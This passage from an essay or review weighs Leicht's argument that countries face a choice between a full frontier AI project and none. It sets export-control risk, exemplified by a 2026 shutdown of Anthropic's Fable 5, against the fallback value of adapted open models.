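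Leicht objects that this leaves a country dependent on others when it matters most. In 2026, according to Leicht, the American government used export controls to shut down Anthropic's Fable 5, then the leading model, over domestic cybersecurity concerns. Allied countries lost access too, though the decision was not aimed at them. If the best models become decisive for the economy and defence, and the United States keeps them for itself, a model several months old will be of little help.

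Staying only a few months behind would also become harder if the best models were secret. Developers that follow the leaders learn by using their public models and training on the answers. They could no longer do either, while the leaders' coding agents would speed up the leaders' own research. If access remains open, Leicht thinks a country would do better to buy foreign models than to pay for a slightly worse one of its own. A country's choice is therefore between a full frontier project and none.

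This is a strong argument against spending, say, $20 billion on a public laboratory meant to match OpenAI. It is a weaker argument against adapting open models, because access could also fail briefly or only for certain uses. The Fable shutdown was temporary, and Anthropic was selling a newer Fable model by November. A hospital running a downloaded model on its own computers could have kept using it throughout the shutdown. Leicht accepts that domestic models have such benefits and supports encouraging private companies to make them.

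A frontier project would not end dependence either, because it would need American-designed chips and, at first, American coding agents, for which Leicht sets aside $3 billion. Leicht replies that Europe and its partners could threaten to withhold the machines and materials that chipmakers need, but this would be a risky use of their best bargaining tool.

Leicht does not expect governments to find $500 billion, and for now recommends that they negotiate access to American models and help their industries use them well. An adapted open model is a useful fallback if those negotiations fail, but it depends on someone continuing to publish strong open models. The best currently come from Chinese companies, and a middle power has no more control over them than over American ones.
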